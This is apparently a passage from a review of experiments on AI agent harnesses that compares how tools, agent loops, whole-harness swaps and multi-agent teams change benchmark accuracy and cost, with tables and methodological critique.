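Call gain is the share of all questions that the model failed without the tool and solved after calling it. Schema gain is the share that it failed without the tool and solved when the tool was available but not called. The two harm terms are the shares that it solved without the tool and got wrong when the tool was available, with and without a call. Suppose that, on a test of 100 questions, the model recovers eight failures after a call and two without one, and loses three successes after a call and one without. The net effect is 8 + 2 − 3 − 1 = 6 percentage points,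 although 14 answers changed.

These terms describe where the scores changed but do not fully explain why. Because the model chooses when to call a tool, call gain can include questions it would have solved under the new prompt without the call. Ordinary variation between runs can also count as a gain or a harm. Ma and colleagues reduced that variation by making the model always pick its most probable next token.

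They also checked whether agents improve because of training rather than tool access. They trained both models by rewarding correct answers, once with the tool and once without, and then tested them without it. Qwen2.5-VL scored 63.6% if it had trained with the tool and 64.4% if it had not. Qwen3-VL scored 68.1% and 67.8%. Most of the improvement from training with the tool remained when they took the tool away. A researcher who compares a trained tool-using agent with the original model will therefore credit the tool with gains that training alone could have produced.

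### Keeping the call or the result

Guo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *With Tools or Because of Tools?*, separate the tool call from its result by editing transcripts. They study Thyme and DeepEyesV2, two models trained to write code that manipulates images or makes calculations. In the tool-free setting, they instruct the same model not to write code. In the format-only setting, they keep the model's call, including the code, but replace the result with an empty placeholder. In the result-only setting, they keep the result and delete the call. The model then produces its final answer from the edited transcript.

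On ChartQA, a set of questions about charts, DeepEyesV2 scored 88.1% with tools and 83.3% without. It still scored 87.1% when the transcript kept the tool calls but not the results, so most of its 4.8-point gain did not depend on seeing the code's output. With the results but not the calls, it scored only 80.2%. Writing the code may have helped the model work out the answer, and a result may be hard to interpret without the code that produced it. However, blanking the results may not remove all the information they contained, because when an agent makes several calls, the code in a later one can include a number from an earlier result.

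DeepEyesV2's answers generally stayed closer to those from its tool-enabled run when the transcript kept only the tool calls than when it kept only the results. Thyme showed the opposite pattern, but the difference was slight. On questions about real-world images, its success or failure matched the tool-enabled run on 99.4% of questions with only the results and 99.2% with only the calls.

Guo and colleagues also asked which problems the agents could solve only with tools. They compared each agent with the same agent without tools and with a separate model they had trained to reason in text. They found that 93.2% of the problems DeepEyesV2 solved with tools were also solved by at least one of these two. For Thyme, the figure was 96.0%. Where DeepEyesV2 called a tool, 9.3% of its answers changed from wrong without tools to right with them, and 9.4% changed from right to wrong. For Thyme, these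 figures were 4.5% and 4.0%.

The balance of repairs and errors is stronger evidence than the overlap figures that these tools added little. The overlap figures depend on how many alternative settings the experimenter allows, since two settings have two chances to solve each problem, and some benchmarks include multiple-choice questions, which can be guessed. They also need to be compared with a second tool-enabled run. If an agent repeats only 95% of its own successes, an overlap of 93% leaves very little that only the tool could explain. Thyme's overlap is also high partly because it seldom used its tools, with only 16 tool-using runs on the chart questions. These results show only that these two agents gained little from image tools on these benchmarks, not that such tools are useless.

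### Crossing toolboxes with loops

Dang, Dao and Jiang (2026) varied both the tools and the loop in *Open, Reliable, and Collective*, whereas the experiments above varied only the tools. They tested their own toolbox, OpenTools, in several agent frameworks and compared it with the toolbox of an earlier system, OctoTools. OpenTools has 42 tools and OctoTools has 13, for jobs such as web search, calculation and image analysis. The frameworks include ReAct, OctoTools' own loop (which separates planning from execution), and a multi-agent pipeline with a planner, generator, verifier and composer.

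The figures are average scores over 15 benchmarks, in percent.

| Model and toolbox | Prompting, no tools | ReAct | OctoTools loop | Multi-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini, no toolbox | 42.16 | | | |
| gpt-4o-mini, 13 tools | | 49.27 | 45.84 | |
| gpt-4o-mini, 42 tools | | 58.22 | 56.00 | |
| gpt-5-mini, no toolbox | 73.49 | | | |
| gpt-5-mini, 13 tools | | 74.23 | 71.10 | 71.67 |
| gpt-5-mini, 42 tools | | 78.08 | 75.83 | 75.15 |

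With gpt-4o-mini, an older small model from OpenAI, ReAct's relative gain over prompting rises from 16.86% with the smaller toolbox to 38.09% with the larger one (from 7.1 to 16.1 percentage points). The OctoTools loop's gain rises from 8.70% to 32.83% (from 3.7 to 13.8 points). The simpler ReAct loop does better with either toolbox. Someone who saw only the OctoTools result with the larger toolbox might credit its planner with a gain that depends largely on the tools.

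We can read the cells with tools as a factorial design. For gpt-4o-mini, the larger toolbox adds 9.0 points under ReAct and 10.2 under the OctoTools loop. Moving from ReAct to the OctoTools loop lowers the score by 3.4 points with the smaller toolbox and 2.2 with the larger one, so the interaction is 1.2 points. For gpt-5-mini, the larger toolbox adds 3.5 to 4.7 points, depending on the loop, and both elaborate frameworks again score below ReAct on average. Dang and colleagues designed the experiment to show the value of better tools, but it also gives some evidence that these forms of orchestration did not improve scores on average across the benchmarks.

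The result was different on GAIA, the only benchmark in their "agent" category. With gpt-5-mini, the multi-agent pipeline scored 53.9% and ReAct 52.0% using the smaller toolbox, and 66.1% and 55.9% using the larger one. The pipeline's advantage grew from about 2 points to 10, perhaps because a team that divides up a difficult task can make better use of many tools. One benchmark can't establish that explanation, but it does point to a possible interaction between orchestration and tools that isn't visible in the averages and matters for choosing an agent.

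The design is not a full factorial. The prompting condition has neither tools nor an agent loop, so it doesn't show how ReAct or OctoTools would perform with tools off. The multi-agent pipeline ran with only one of the two models. Dang and colleagues chose a subset of tools for each task. They selected the OpenTools subsets by a greedy search, but took the OctoTools subsets from the earlier OctoTools paper, where those subsets had performed best. The toolbox effect therefore includes the effect of tool selection, and such a search will overstate a toolbox's performance if it uses the same questions as the final test.

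The larger toolbox has more than three times as many tools as the original and covers more kinds of task, so tool quality, the explanation that Dang and colleagues emphasise, is not the only difference. Seven of the 42 tools, and four of the original 13, work by prompting a language model. When an agent calls one of these, another model does some of the reasoning, so changing the toolbox also changes how much of the reasoning happens outside the main loop.

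### The same switch in different harnesses

In *The Tool Illusion*, Lou, Peng and colleagues (2026) varied models, toolsets and frameworks for agents that operate websites. Tools "off" was a milder condition in this experiment, because the agent could always click and type in the browser. Turning tools on added shortcuts, such as a single call that searches a shop. People wrote the shortcuts for Hybrid-Agent, and language models wrote those for WALT and SkillWeaver. The table gives success rates on WebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites, first without and then with the added tools.

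| Model | WALT (%) | SkillWeaver (%) | Hybrid-Agent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52.9 → 50.9 | 39.2 → 37.4 | 36.5 → 49.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 46.2 → 46.0 | 26.0 → 27.3 | 19.3 → 38.9 |
| GPT-5-nano | 24.4 → 28.6 | 11.0 → 13.1 | 10.1 → 22.5 |

Lou and colleagues conclude that model-written tools reliably help only models clearly weaker than the one that wrote them. They varied which model wrote WALT's tools on one site, a copy of Reddit. GPT-5 scored 47.4% with no added tools, 37.7% with tools written by the older GPT-4o and 48.2% with tools it had written itself. GPT-5-nano scored 17.5% with no added tools and improved with every set, reaching 29.8% with GPT-5's. The pattern is plausible, but a gain of 0.8 points on one site is too small to show that GPT-5 benefits from its own tools.

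Strong models can also benefit from tools. GPT-5 gained 13.4 points from the human-written shortcuts, which connect directly to the websites' own software. On the PHREEQC questions, the strongest models gained the most, probably because the simulator computed quantities they could not work out alone and they were better at operating it. In the OpenTools experiment, gpt-4o-mini gained more than gpt-5-mini, which could already answer most of the questions. The gain seems to depend on what the tool adds to the model's own abilities and on whether the model can use it well, and a general ranking of models by strength doesn't establish either.

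Newer models can still gain a lot from a package of tools. *OpenVLHarness* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports average gains of 9.7 to 12.6 points for eight models on 22 visual benchmarks, including an increase from 60.3% to 70.2% for GPT-6 Astra. Extra thinking is unlikely to explain these gains, because GPT-6 Luna with the harness at medium reasoning effort beat the same model without tools at maximum effort by at least 7.7 points, for at most 37% of the model-token cost. But the harness also changes how the model receives tool outputs and stores images and measurements for later use, so the gain is the combined effect of the tools and the harness. In two other harnesses with tools, Codex and Visual Sketchpad, GPT-6 Luna scored slightly below its average without tools.

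A large gain from tools doesn't show that the surrounding harness is good, either. Hybrid-Agent's shortcuts raised GPT-5's score from 36.5% to 49.9%, but WALT scored 52.9% without any added tools. WALT also gave the model screenshots, which Hybrid-Agent did not, so the difference between the two frameworks' scores can't be credited to the loop alone. Switching tools on and off inside either framework estimates the effect of those tools for that model and loop. Measuring whether the loop itself helps also requires running different loops with the same tools.

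## Experiments that swap the whole harness

A harness swap keeps the model and the tasks the same and replaces all the software between them. Some researchers who run these experiments find that the choice of harness can matter more than the choice of model. Others find that it barely changes how many tasks an agent solves, though it can multiply the cost.

### The claim that harnesses matter more than models

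Zhang, Xu and colleagues defend what they call the Binding Constraint Thesis. It holds that, on long tasks and among frontier models of similar ability, scores often vary as much with the harness as with the model, or more. Writing B(M,H) for the score of model M in harness H, they compare two variances:

HV(M) = Var_H[B(M,H)]  
MV(H) = Var_M[B(M,H)]

HV is the variance of one model's scores across harnesses. MV is the variance of scores across models in one harness.

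To measure them, they built three harnesses and ran three models in each on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The minimal harness adds every step to the prompt and has no retries or checks. The improved harness shortens the history, retrieves relevant earlier steps and retries failed tool calls. The full harness also makes the model check each step, looks for repeated actions and can return to an earlier state. Scores are average pass rates over two runs, in percent, and variances are in squared percentage points.

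| Harness | GLM-5.1 | GPT-5.4 | Kimi K2.6 | MV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 52.5 | 55.0 | 52.0 | 1.72 |
| Improved | 56.5 | 58.5 | 59.0 | 1.17 |
| Full | 65.5 | 63.5 | 60.5 | 4.22 |
| HV | 29.56 | 12.17 | 13.72 | |

Moving from the minimal to the full harness raised scores by 8.5 to 13.0 points, while changing the model within one harness moved them by 2.5 to 5.0 points. The average HV is 18.48 and the average MV is 2.37, a ratio of 7.8.

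The total variance of the nine scores also splits exactly into three parts:

Var(B) = Var_M[E_H(B)] + Var_H[E_M(B)] + interaction

The variance among the nine scores has three parts. The first is the variance of the three models' average scores, and the second is the variance of the three harnesses' average scores. The third is the interaction, the remainder that arises because some models gain more than others from the same harness. In this table, the total is 19.0 and the rounded parts are 0.6, 16.7 and 1.8, so the harness accounts for 88% of the variance. The ratio of average HV to average MV is 7.8, rather than about 30 (16.7 divided by 0.6), because both averages include the interaction.

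### What the ratio depends on

Zhang, Xu and colleagues chose models that scored within 0.8 points of each other on a public coding leaderboard, and they designed the harnesses to differ. Both choices raise the ratio of HV to MV. If they had replaced Kimi K2.6 with a model that scored 20 points lower in every harness, the average HV would have stayed the same, but the average MV would have risen from 2.37 to about 104, and the ratio would have fallen from 7.8 to below 0.2.

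Two other experiments show the same thing with real data. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) ran three models in seven general-purpose harnesses on 350 programming tasks, three times each. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) ran three models with downloadable weights in three harnesses on 642 tasks. For all three experiments, the last column gives the ratio calculated from the scores.

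| Experiment | Gap between best and worst harness, by model (points) | Average HV ÷ average MV |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Xu and colleagues | 8.5, 8.5, 13.0 | 7.8 |
| Zheng and colleagues | 10.2, 10.2, 24.3 | 0.3 |
| Dan and colleagues | 0.9, 1.7, 7.5 | 0.2 |

Zheng and colleagues found larger harness gaps than Zhang, Xu and colleagues, but their ratio of harness gap to model gap is far lower because their models differ more. A ratio of 7.8 is therefore poor evidence that harness effects are large, and a poor guide for choosing between a strong model and a weak one.

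The thesis covers only models of similar ability, so these low ratios don't refute it. A closer test uses only the two well-matched models in the experiment by Dan and colleagues, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, and gives a ratio of about 0.8. Zhang, Xu and colleagues accept that a ratio below 1 would count against the thesis. But all six scores lie between 95% and 98%, which leaves little room for any harness to improve them, and chance could easily put the ratio above or below 1.

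Dan and colleagues also report that the harness explains 0.3% of the variance in outcomes, against 2.7% for the model and 32% for the task. The 0.3% isn't directly comparable with the 88% in the other experiment because the denominators differ. Dan and colleagues divide by the variance of single pass-or-fail outcomes, most of which comes from differences between tasks and from chance. To put the scores from Zhang, Xu and colleagues on the same scale, we can use their average pass rate of 58%, which gives one outcome a variance of 0.58 × 0.42, or about 2,430 squared percentage points. The harness variance of 16.7 is 0.7% of that, and the model variance of 0.6 is 0.02%. The 0.7% corresponds to a rise in the average pass rate from 53% to 63%, so a tiny share of outcome variance can still be an effect that users would notice.

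The harnesses in the 7.8 experiment also differ in their tools. The minimal harness offers every available tool, with long descriptions and raw error messages. The improved and full harnesses offer only a subset relevant to the task, with short descriptions and structured errors. The step from the improved to the full harness doesn't change these settings, so it comes closer to isolating orchestration, although it also tightens the permission rules. That step adds 9.0 points for GLM-5.1, 5.0 for GPT-5.4 and 1.5 for Kimi K2.6, on average about half of the total gain. The other half comes from the step from the minimal to the improved harness, which changes tools and orchestration together.

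Two runs per combination are few, but chance is unlikely to explain gains this large. The two runs never differed by more than one task, which is less variation than agents usually show. The ratio is less stable than the scores because its denominator is small, and it fell from 8.7 in the first run to 6.8 in the second.

### Studies that find small differences in accuracy

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ask whether swapping the harness changes more than rerunning the same one. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness whose only tool is a shell. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a rerun changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median. A harness swap also changed 13%, while a model swap changed 26%. The agents edited about the same files after a harness swap as after a rerun.

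Each harness had the top score with at least two of the seven models, so none led consistently. Liu and Han compared four models on the other 445 tasks they could score. Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2. The interval excludes even a 2-point difference, which is evidence that the two harnesses are close on average.

There were exceptions for particular models, and a harness that does badly with one model can do well with another. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses on the larger set. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks, but by less than 2 on the larger set. The 14-point lead appeared in both runs, with a 90% interval from 7 to 23 points, but it is the largest of 21 such differences, so chance has probably inflated it.

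In *Harness or Model?*, Arjmandi (2026) tested the common assumption that a model works best in its own vendor's harness by comparing vendor harnesses with deepagents, which works with models from any vendor. On 80 tasks that the models were unlikely to have seen in training, the vendor's harness scored 1.25 points lower than deepagents with Claude Opus 4.8 (95% interval −10.0 to +7.5) and 1.25 points higher with GPT-5.5 (−4.4 to +6.9). Unlike the result for Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent, these results are compatible with an advantage of several points for either harness.

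The average for Claude Opus 4.8 also combines two opposite results. The vendor's harness was 9.0 points behind on 61 tasks from private code repositories and 23.7 points ahead on 19 programming-contest problems. Weighting these by the number of tasks gives −1.25. When Arjmandi shuffled the task labels, a difference this large between the two groups appeared in only 0.3% of shuffles. But Arjmandi chose the split after seeing the results and treats the pattern as a hypothesis for a new experiment. If it holds up, the overall average is a poor guide for a company that mostly maintains its own code.

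Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. Pass rates differed by 0 to 8 percentage points between harnesses. With so few tasks, each one is worth 2 points, and zero is well inside the intervals for all but the largest gap.

In *From Evidence to Action*, Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave the harnesses the same tools, which none of the experiments above did. Their simulated workplace tasks require an agent to gather evidence before it acts, such as confirming that a charge is a duplicate before refunding it. They ran five models on 570 tasks three times, both in a harness associated with each model's developer and in a shared ReAct loop.

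| Model | Developer's harness (%) | ReAct (%) | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 62.6 | 58.4 | +4.2 (−0.7 to +9.1) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.7 | 56.0 | +4.7 (0.0 to +9.5) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 57.9 | 53.5 | +4.4 (+1.1 to +7.9) |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 62.1 | 59.3 | +2.8 (−1.2 to +6.8) |
| GLM-5.2 | 28.6 | 35.4 | −6.8 (−11.2 to −2.5) |

The results fit a modest advantage for the developer's harness with four models and a clear disadvantage with the fifth, GLM, better than they fit one gain, one loss and three cases with no effect. Only the intervals for DeepSeek and GLM exclude zero, but the estimates for Claude, GPT and DeepSeek are almost identical, and only the widths of their intervals differ.

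An agent can also behave differently in two harnesses even when its pass rates are similar. On tasks that called for one action, GLM-5.2 failed about as often in both harnesses. In ZCode, its developer's harness, it nearly always failed by acting too early. In the ReAct loop, it failed by acting too early 29% of the time and by not acting at all 37% of the time. A company that lets an agent issue refunds would care a lot about that difference.

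### Shell-only harnesses and structured tools

Harnesses also differ in how they let a model work with files. In mini-SWE-agent, the model does everything through shell commands. Other harnesses add structured tools, with separate calls for reading, searching and editing. Dan and colleagues compared mini-SWE-agent with two such harnesses, Pi and OpenCode. The table gives the percentage of the 642 tasks solved.

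| Model | mini-SWE-agent (shell only) | Pi (structured) | OpenCode (structured) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6 | 96.6 | 96.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5 | 96.0 | 97.7 |
| Inkling | 89.9 | 84.1 | 91.6 |

With GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, structured tools made little difference. Inkling's scores varied more across harnesses, but the largest gap was between the two harnesses with structured tools. The shell-only harness, mini-SWE-agent, scored between them, so structured tools alone can't explain why Pi did badly. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of tools, because mini-SWE-agent stopped any command after 30 seconds and the other two harnesses did not.

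Liu and Han ran a cleaner test inside Claude Code. They removed the file-editing tools in one condition and the shell in another, leaving the rest of the harness unchanged. Claude Opus 5 solved 35 or 36 of the 45 hardest tasks in three unmodified runs, and its score stayed within one task of that range after either removal. With only 45 tasks, the test could miss a difference of several percentage points, but the result agrees with the experiment by Xu, Saghir and colleagues described earlier, in which six sets of coding tools gave similar success rates. A capable model can apparently do the same work with either kind of tool, as long as it has a way to read files, change them and run code.

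### Differences in cost

Studies that find small differences in accuracy often find large differences in cost. With GLM-5.3-Flash on the hardest tasks, Liu and Han found that Claude Code cost three to four times as much per attempt as OpenCode. Claude Code succeeded in 41 of 90 attempts and OpenCode in 36, a difference that chance could explain. With Claude Opus 5.5 on the same tasks, the most expensive harness cost only 8% more than the cheapest.

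Token use depends on how much text a harness sends at each step and how many steps the model takes. Claude Code sends 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool definitions with every step, OpenCode 7,000 and mini-SWE-agent 800. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 141 steps in mini-SWE-agent and 104 in Claude Code. Each step also resends the growing history, so mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens of the three despite its shorter instructions and tool definitions.

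Dan and colleagues also found that the harness's effect depended on the model. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent, while GLM-5.3 used 3.5 to 3.7 million in every harness.

Vats and Golev report that OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, another coding harness. This is probably a large overestimate. With one of the models, Goose's recorded total works out at about 13,500 tokens per task, or 750 per turn. Those 750 tokens are fewer than mini-SWE-agent sends before it adds any history, although Vats and Golev describe Goose as a heavyweight harness that loads a list of the project's files at the start. Goose's total therefore probably leaves out much of the text that it resent on each turn. Vats and Golev say that differences in accounting may contribute to the ratio but maintain that it is robust because it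 uses totals, which is true only if the totals for both harnesses count the same things.

Arjmandi corrected an error of this kind. Some software counts cached text, which providers charge at a lower rate, as part of the input, and some counts it separately. Arjmandi originally counted it twice for deepagents and reported that deepagents cost 2.6 times as much per solved task as the vendor's harness with Claude Opus 4.8, and 1.8 times as much with GPT-5.5. The corrected ratios are 1.3 to 1.6 with Opus and 1.2 with GPT-5.5. The Opus ratio is still uncertain because 58 runs left no usage record. It could be anywhere from 0.7 to 2.3, depending on which harness incurred the missing cost.

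### Where large gaps in accuracy come from

Tight limits explain part of the disagreement. Zhang, Xu and colleagues allowed 50 steps per task and 4,096 tokens per reply. In their logs, agents in the minimal harness often found a plausible fix and then ran out of steps. The scores were also low for these models. GPT-5.4 scored 63.5% in the full harness, while Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a small open model, scored between 63% and 68% on nearly the whole benchmark in the three harnesses Liu and Han tested. The task samples are not identical, but Zhang, Xu and colleagues chose theirs to keep the benchmark's mix of difficulty. Rules for trimming the history and recovering from errors should matter most when steps and tokens are tightly limited.

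In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) tested this more directly by changing how one harness manages context. The new version shortens old tool results as the context fills up and responds when the agent repeats itself or stalls. With a context window of 20,480 tokens, it raised the number of solved tasks from 43 to 72 out of 169. With a wide window, the two versions performed similarly on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, but the new version still had a higher average partial score on a third benchmark.

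A limit can also affect only one combination of model and harness. When Qwen3.8-27B wrote a reply that exceeded the maximum length, Claude Code prompted it to continue but OpenCode did not. These overlong replies ended 34 of OpenCode's attempts on the larger task set, and 33 of those attempts failed. When Liu and Han raised the maximum on the affected tasks, OpenCode's successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts. Chance could explain that rise (p = 0.076), but the length limit is a plausible cause. If it did lower OpenCode's results, its poor score is little evidence about its other rules.

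Faulty connections between a harness and a benchmark can produce much larger gaps. Zheng and colleagues ran the harness OpenClaw with the same model and two adapters, the code that links a harness to the benchmark. With the basic adapter, the model had to write its changes as a patch, a text file in a strict format, and 69% of the patches could not be applied. With the full adapter, the model edited the files and the benchmark software produced the patch, which raised the score from 19.3% to 71.2%. That 52-point difference is more than twice the largest gap between harnesses in the study, and it is almost no evidence of how well OpenClaw plans or checks its work.

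Some harnesses spend less than others. In the comparison by Zheng and colleagues, Hermes Agent scored highest with every model and GenericAgent lowest, so the gaps are unlikely to be due to chance. But GenericAgent also cost the least with every model. With GLM 5.1, running the whole benchmark cost $86 on GenericAgent and $389 on Hermes Agent. Removing GenericAgent and a second harness derived from it reduces the gaps from 10.2, 24.3 and 10.2 points to 4.4, 10.3 and 5.6. The remaining gaps are large enough to matter, especially for the weakest model.

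That model, Qwen 3.6-flash, had the widest gap between harnesses. Inkling, the weakest model in the experiment by Dan and colleagues, also had the widest gap in its experiment. Weaker models may depend more on the harness to keep them on track. The pattern also arises partly because a model that solves 97% of tasks in one harness can't do much better in another. Weaker models don't always have wider gaps, however. In Liu and Han's experiment, Qwen3.8-27B had a wider gap than the weaker Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

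A poor fit between model and harness is another possible cause, and it can happen even when both come from the same developer. GLM-5.2 did worse in its developer's harness than in a generic loop. According to Liu and Han, the developer advertises that this harness beats Claude Code by 2.4 points with a later model, GLM-5.3. Both results could be right, but neither is enough to predict how the harness will do with the next model.

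Small samples can create spurious gaps or hide real ones, but they can't explain the largest gaps. Some of these come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of agents. Zhang, Xu and colleagues cite its results for two harnesses on SWE-bench Verified Mini, which has 50 tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in one harness and 34% in the other, GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%, and the gap for o4-mini was nearly 48 points. A 34-point gap on 50 tasks is a difference of 17 tasks, far more than ordinary variation between runs would produce.

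### What a swap cannot show

The leaderboard's two harnesses differ in several ways at once. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes the higher-scoring one, SWE-Agent, as a specialist agent with its own interface for editing code repositories. The other is a generalist agent with general-purpose tools. The 34-point gap could come from the editing interface, the instructions written for repository work or the rules of the loop. It could also come from a technical fault, since Kapoor and colleagues warn that harnesses can fail silently and make an agent look weaker than it is.

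Repeating the experiment wouldn't separate these explanations, because every run of SWE-Agent combines the same tools, prompts and rules. Lin and colleagues gave both harnesses the same tools, but the instructions, context management and stopping rules still changed together. They therefore estimated the effect of orchestration as a whole, and can't tell which rule made GLM-5.2 act too early.

A small gap also doesn't show that the parts of a harness have no effect, since better tools could be offsetting a worse loop, as in METR's comparison. Liu and Han found that Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent were within 2 points of each other on average. This rules out a large difference between the two products, but either could still contain a useful or harmful planner.

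### The case for swapping everything

For some decisions, this mixture is what the experimenter should measure. A company that buys a coding agent can't combine Claude Code's file editor with OpenCode's loop unless it wants to build and maintain its own harness. If OpenCode solves more of the company's hard tasks with the company's model, that is a reason to choose OpenCode, even if nobody knows why it does better.

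Forcing every product to use the same tools could also give the wrong answer. Developers write prompts and control rules around particular tools, and removing those tools may disable rules that would work well in the finished product. The experiment would then compare two modified harnesses that nobody uses. For this reason, Vats and Golev treat even a harness's turn limit as part of what they are testing. That is sensible when a buyer will face the same limit, but harder to defend when one harness lacks a limit only because the testing software has no setting for it, as happened with OpenCode in their experiment.

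A buyer should compare cost as well as accuracy. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GenericAgent solved about 250 of the 350 tasks in Zheng and colleagues' benchmark for $12, and Hermes Agent solved 286 for $36. GenericAgent cost about 5 cents per solved task, but each additional task that Hermes Agent solved cost about 67 cents. The extra cost is well worth paying if an engineer would need an hour to fix each failed task, but not if the company can discard failures at no cost.

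Testers of dangerous capabilities have a different reason to change everything at once. To find out whether a model could help someone attack a computer network, a tester needs to estimate the best performance that a determined user could achieve, and that user can change the tools, prompts and loop together. If the tester holds the tools fixed to get a clean comparison, the result may be far below what the model can do. Testing in a single harness can also underestimate the model. On the hardest programming tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had 20 or 21 successes out of 45 in mini-SWE-agent, but 27 in OpenCode.

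METR used whole-harness comparisons to check whether its own harnesses were making models' time horizons look too short. A model's time horizon is roughly how long a task can take a person before the model becomes more likely to fail than succeed. Older tests had suggested that Claude Code and Codex were probably no better than METR's harnesses, and the comparison described earlier, with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, supported this. These results are good evidence that METR wasn't losing much performance by using its own harnesses with those models, though a harness it didn't try could still do better.

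Selecting the harness with the highest score also introduces a bias. If five harnesses are equally good and chance gives each score a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score will be about 3.5 points too high on average. In a safety test, this error is at least on the cautious side, but a buyer could pay more for an advantage that doesn't exist. Running the selected harness again on new tasks removes the bias.

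New tasks matter even more when someone has tuned a harness on the test itself. Zheng and colleagues included a version of GenericAgent that an automated search had improved using feedback from the same 350 tasks. It scored 2.8 to 6.6 points higher than the original, and they warn against treating this as a fair comparison. The improvement may be real, but measuring how much of it would carry over to other work requires tasks that the search never used.

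## Experiments that vary the number of agents under shared tools

Some experimenters have varied only whether one agent does all the work or several agents share it, rather than comparing whole harnesses, and have given every version the same tools.

### Seven workflows with one model and one tool registry

Fu and colleagues built BenchAgent, a framework that runs every workflow with the same model (GPT-4.1), tool registry, answer format and grader. They compared its single agent, Core, with six published multi-agent designs rebuilt inside the framework. The ten benchmarks contain 3,302 questions on mathematics, reading, reasoning, coding and following instructions, and each workflow attempted every question three times. The GAIA scores come from one run of 165 research questions, which they repeated with a second model.

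| Workflow | Ten benchmarks (%) | Recorded tokens per question | GAIA, GPT-4.1 (%) | GAIA, Qwen3-32B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core (single agent) | 76.65 | 23,700 | 37.58 | 30.91 |
| EvoAgent | 79.70 | 30,000 | 36.36 | 24.24 |
| ChatEval | 74.94 | 103,000 | 38.18 | 19.39 |
| LLM-Debate | 74.69 | 33,000 | 36.97 | 17.58 |
| Jarvis | 69.32 | 8,700 | 46.67 | 26.06 |
| CAMEL | 68.59 | 7,700 | 39.39 | 25.45 |
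| AutoGen | 67.89 | 11,600 | 35.76 | 18.79 |

EvoAgent beat Core by about 3 points in all three runs, so variation between runs is unlikely to explain its lead. But about two-thirds of its net gain in correct answers came from one benchmark, a set of reasoning puzzles called BBH. On the other nine benchmarks combined, its lead was 1.2 points. The gain may also come from extra attempts rather than teamwork, because EvoAgent's agents never divide the task. For each question, it writes variations on a prompt, runs up to 16 agents separately and merges five of their answers.

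EvoAgent's recorded token use is suspiciously low for so many attempts. On DROP, a reading test, it averages 5,300 tokens per question and Core averages 7,900, although EvoAgent's agents run on the same core software. The record probably leaves out some calls, in which case EvoAgent uses more tokens than recorded.

Jarvis comes closer to a real division of labour. A controller splits the request into tasks, assigns each to an executor and combines the results. Jarvis solved 77 GAIA tasks, compared with 62 for Core. If we treat the two scores as independent samples, the 95% interval for the 9-point gap runs from about −1.5 to +20 points. Jarvis is also the best of six workflows, so chance has probably inflated its lead. With Qwen3-32B, Jarvis solved eight fewer tasks than Core. The evidence that splitting up research tasks helps is therefore weak, and it comes from only one of the two models.

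ChatEval's logs show more clearly how a team can lose points. Three "expert" agents discuss each question, and a fourth extracts the answer. In one run on school mathematics, Fu and colleagues compared the first expert's initial answer with the final output on 371 questions. The initial answer was right 350 times (94%, the same as Core's score on that benchmark), but the final output was right only 320 times (86%). The later steps corrected 6 wrong answers but lost 36 correct ones. One question was how many pieces of fruit are left when someone with 3 apples, 5 bananas and 6 oranges eats 2 pieces. The experts correctly answered 12, but the workflow returned 10.

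The experiment doesn't quite compare one agent with several, because Core, the "single" agent, can pass web research to a search helper that runs its own loop of up to 10 steps. On tasks with web access, Core is therefore already two agents. AutoGen's low score may also reflect how it divides the tools among its roles. Its critic has no tools and doesn't see the full record of the main agent's tool use, so a critic with tools might do better.

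### One agent against teams of three

Kim and colleagues varied the arrangement of agents while keeping the tools and task prompts the same. They tested nine models on most of their six benchmarks, for 260 configurations in all.

The teams normally had three working agents. In the independent teams, the agents worked separately and an aggregator joined their outputs. In the centralised teams, an additional agent assigned the work and checked the results. In the decentralised teams, the agents debated for three rounds. The hybrid teams added some direct messages between workers to the centralised arrangement. The table gives average scores across models. We calculated some of these scores from the reported relative changes.

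| Benchmark | Single agent (%) | Best team (%) | Worst team (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9 | 63.1, centralised | 55, independent |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9 | 66.4, decentralised | 56, independent |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8 | 34.7, decentralised | 21, independent |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 52.2 | 51.1, hybrid | 44.4, independent |
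| Terminal-Bench (command line) | 34.4 | 35.0, independent | 27.8, centralised |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8 | 34.6, hybrid | 17.0, independent |

Kim and colleagues report these results as relative changes, from +80.8% on Finance Agent to −70.0% on PlanCraft. In percentage points, the gain is 28 and the loss is 40. The gain is larger in relative terms because the single agent scored low on Finance Agent.

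The finance questions divide naturally into separate research tasks. In the traces, one worker covered news and regulation, another read company filings, and a third assessed the effect on operations. The coordinator then combined their findings. A single agent researched these topics one after another and explored each less fully.

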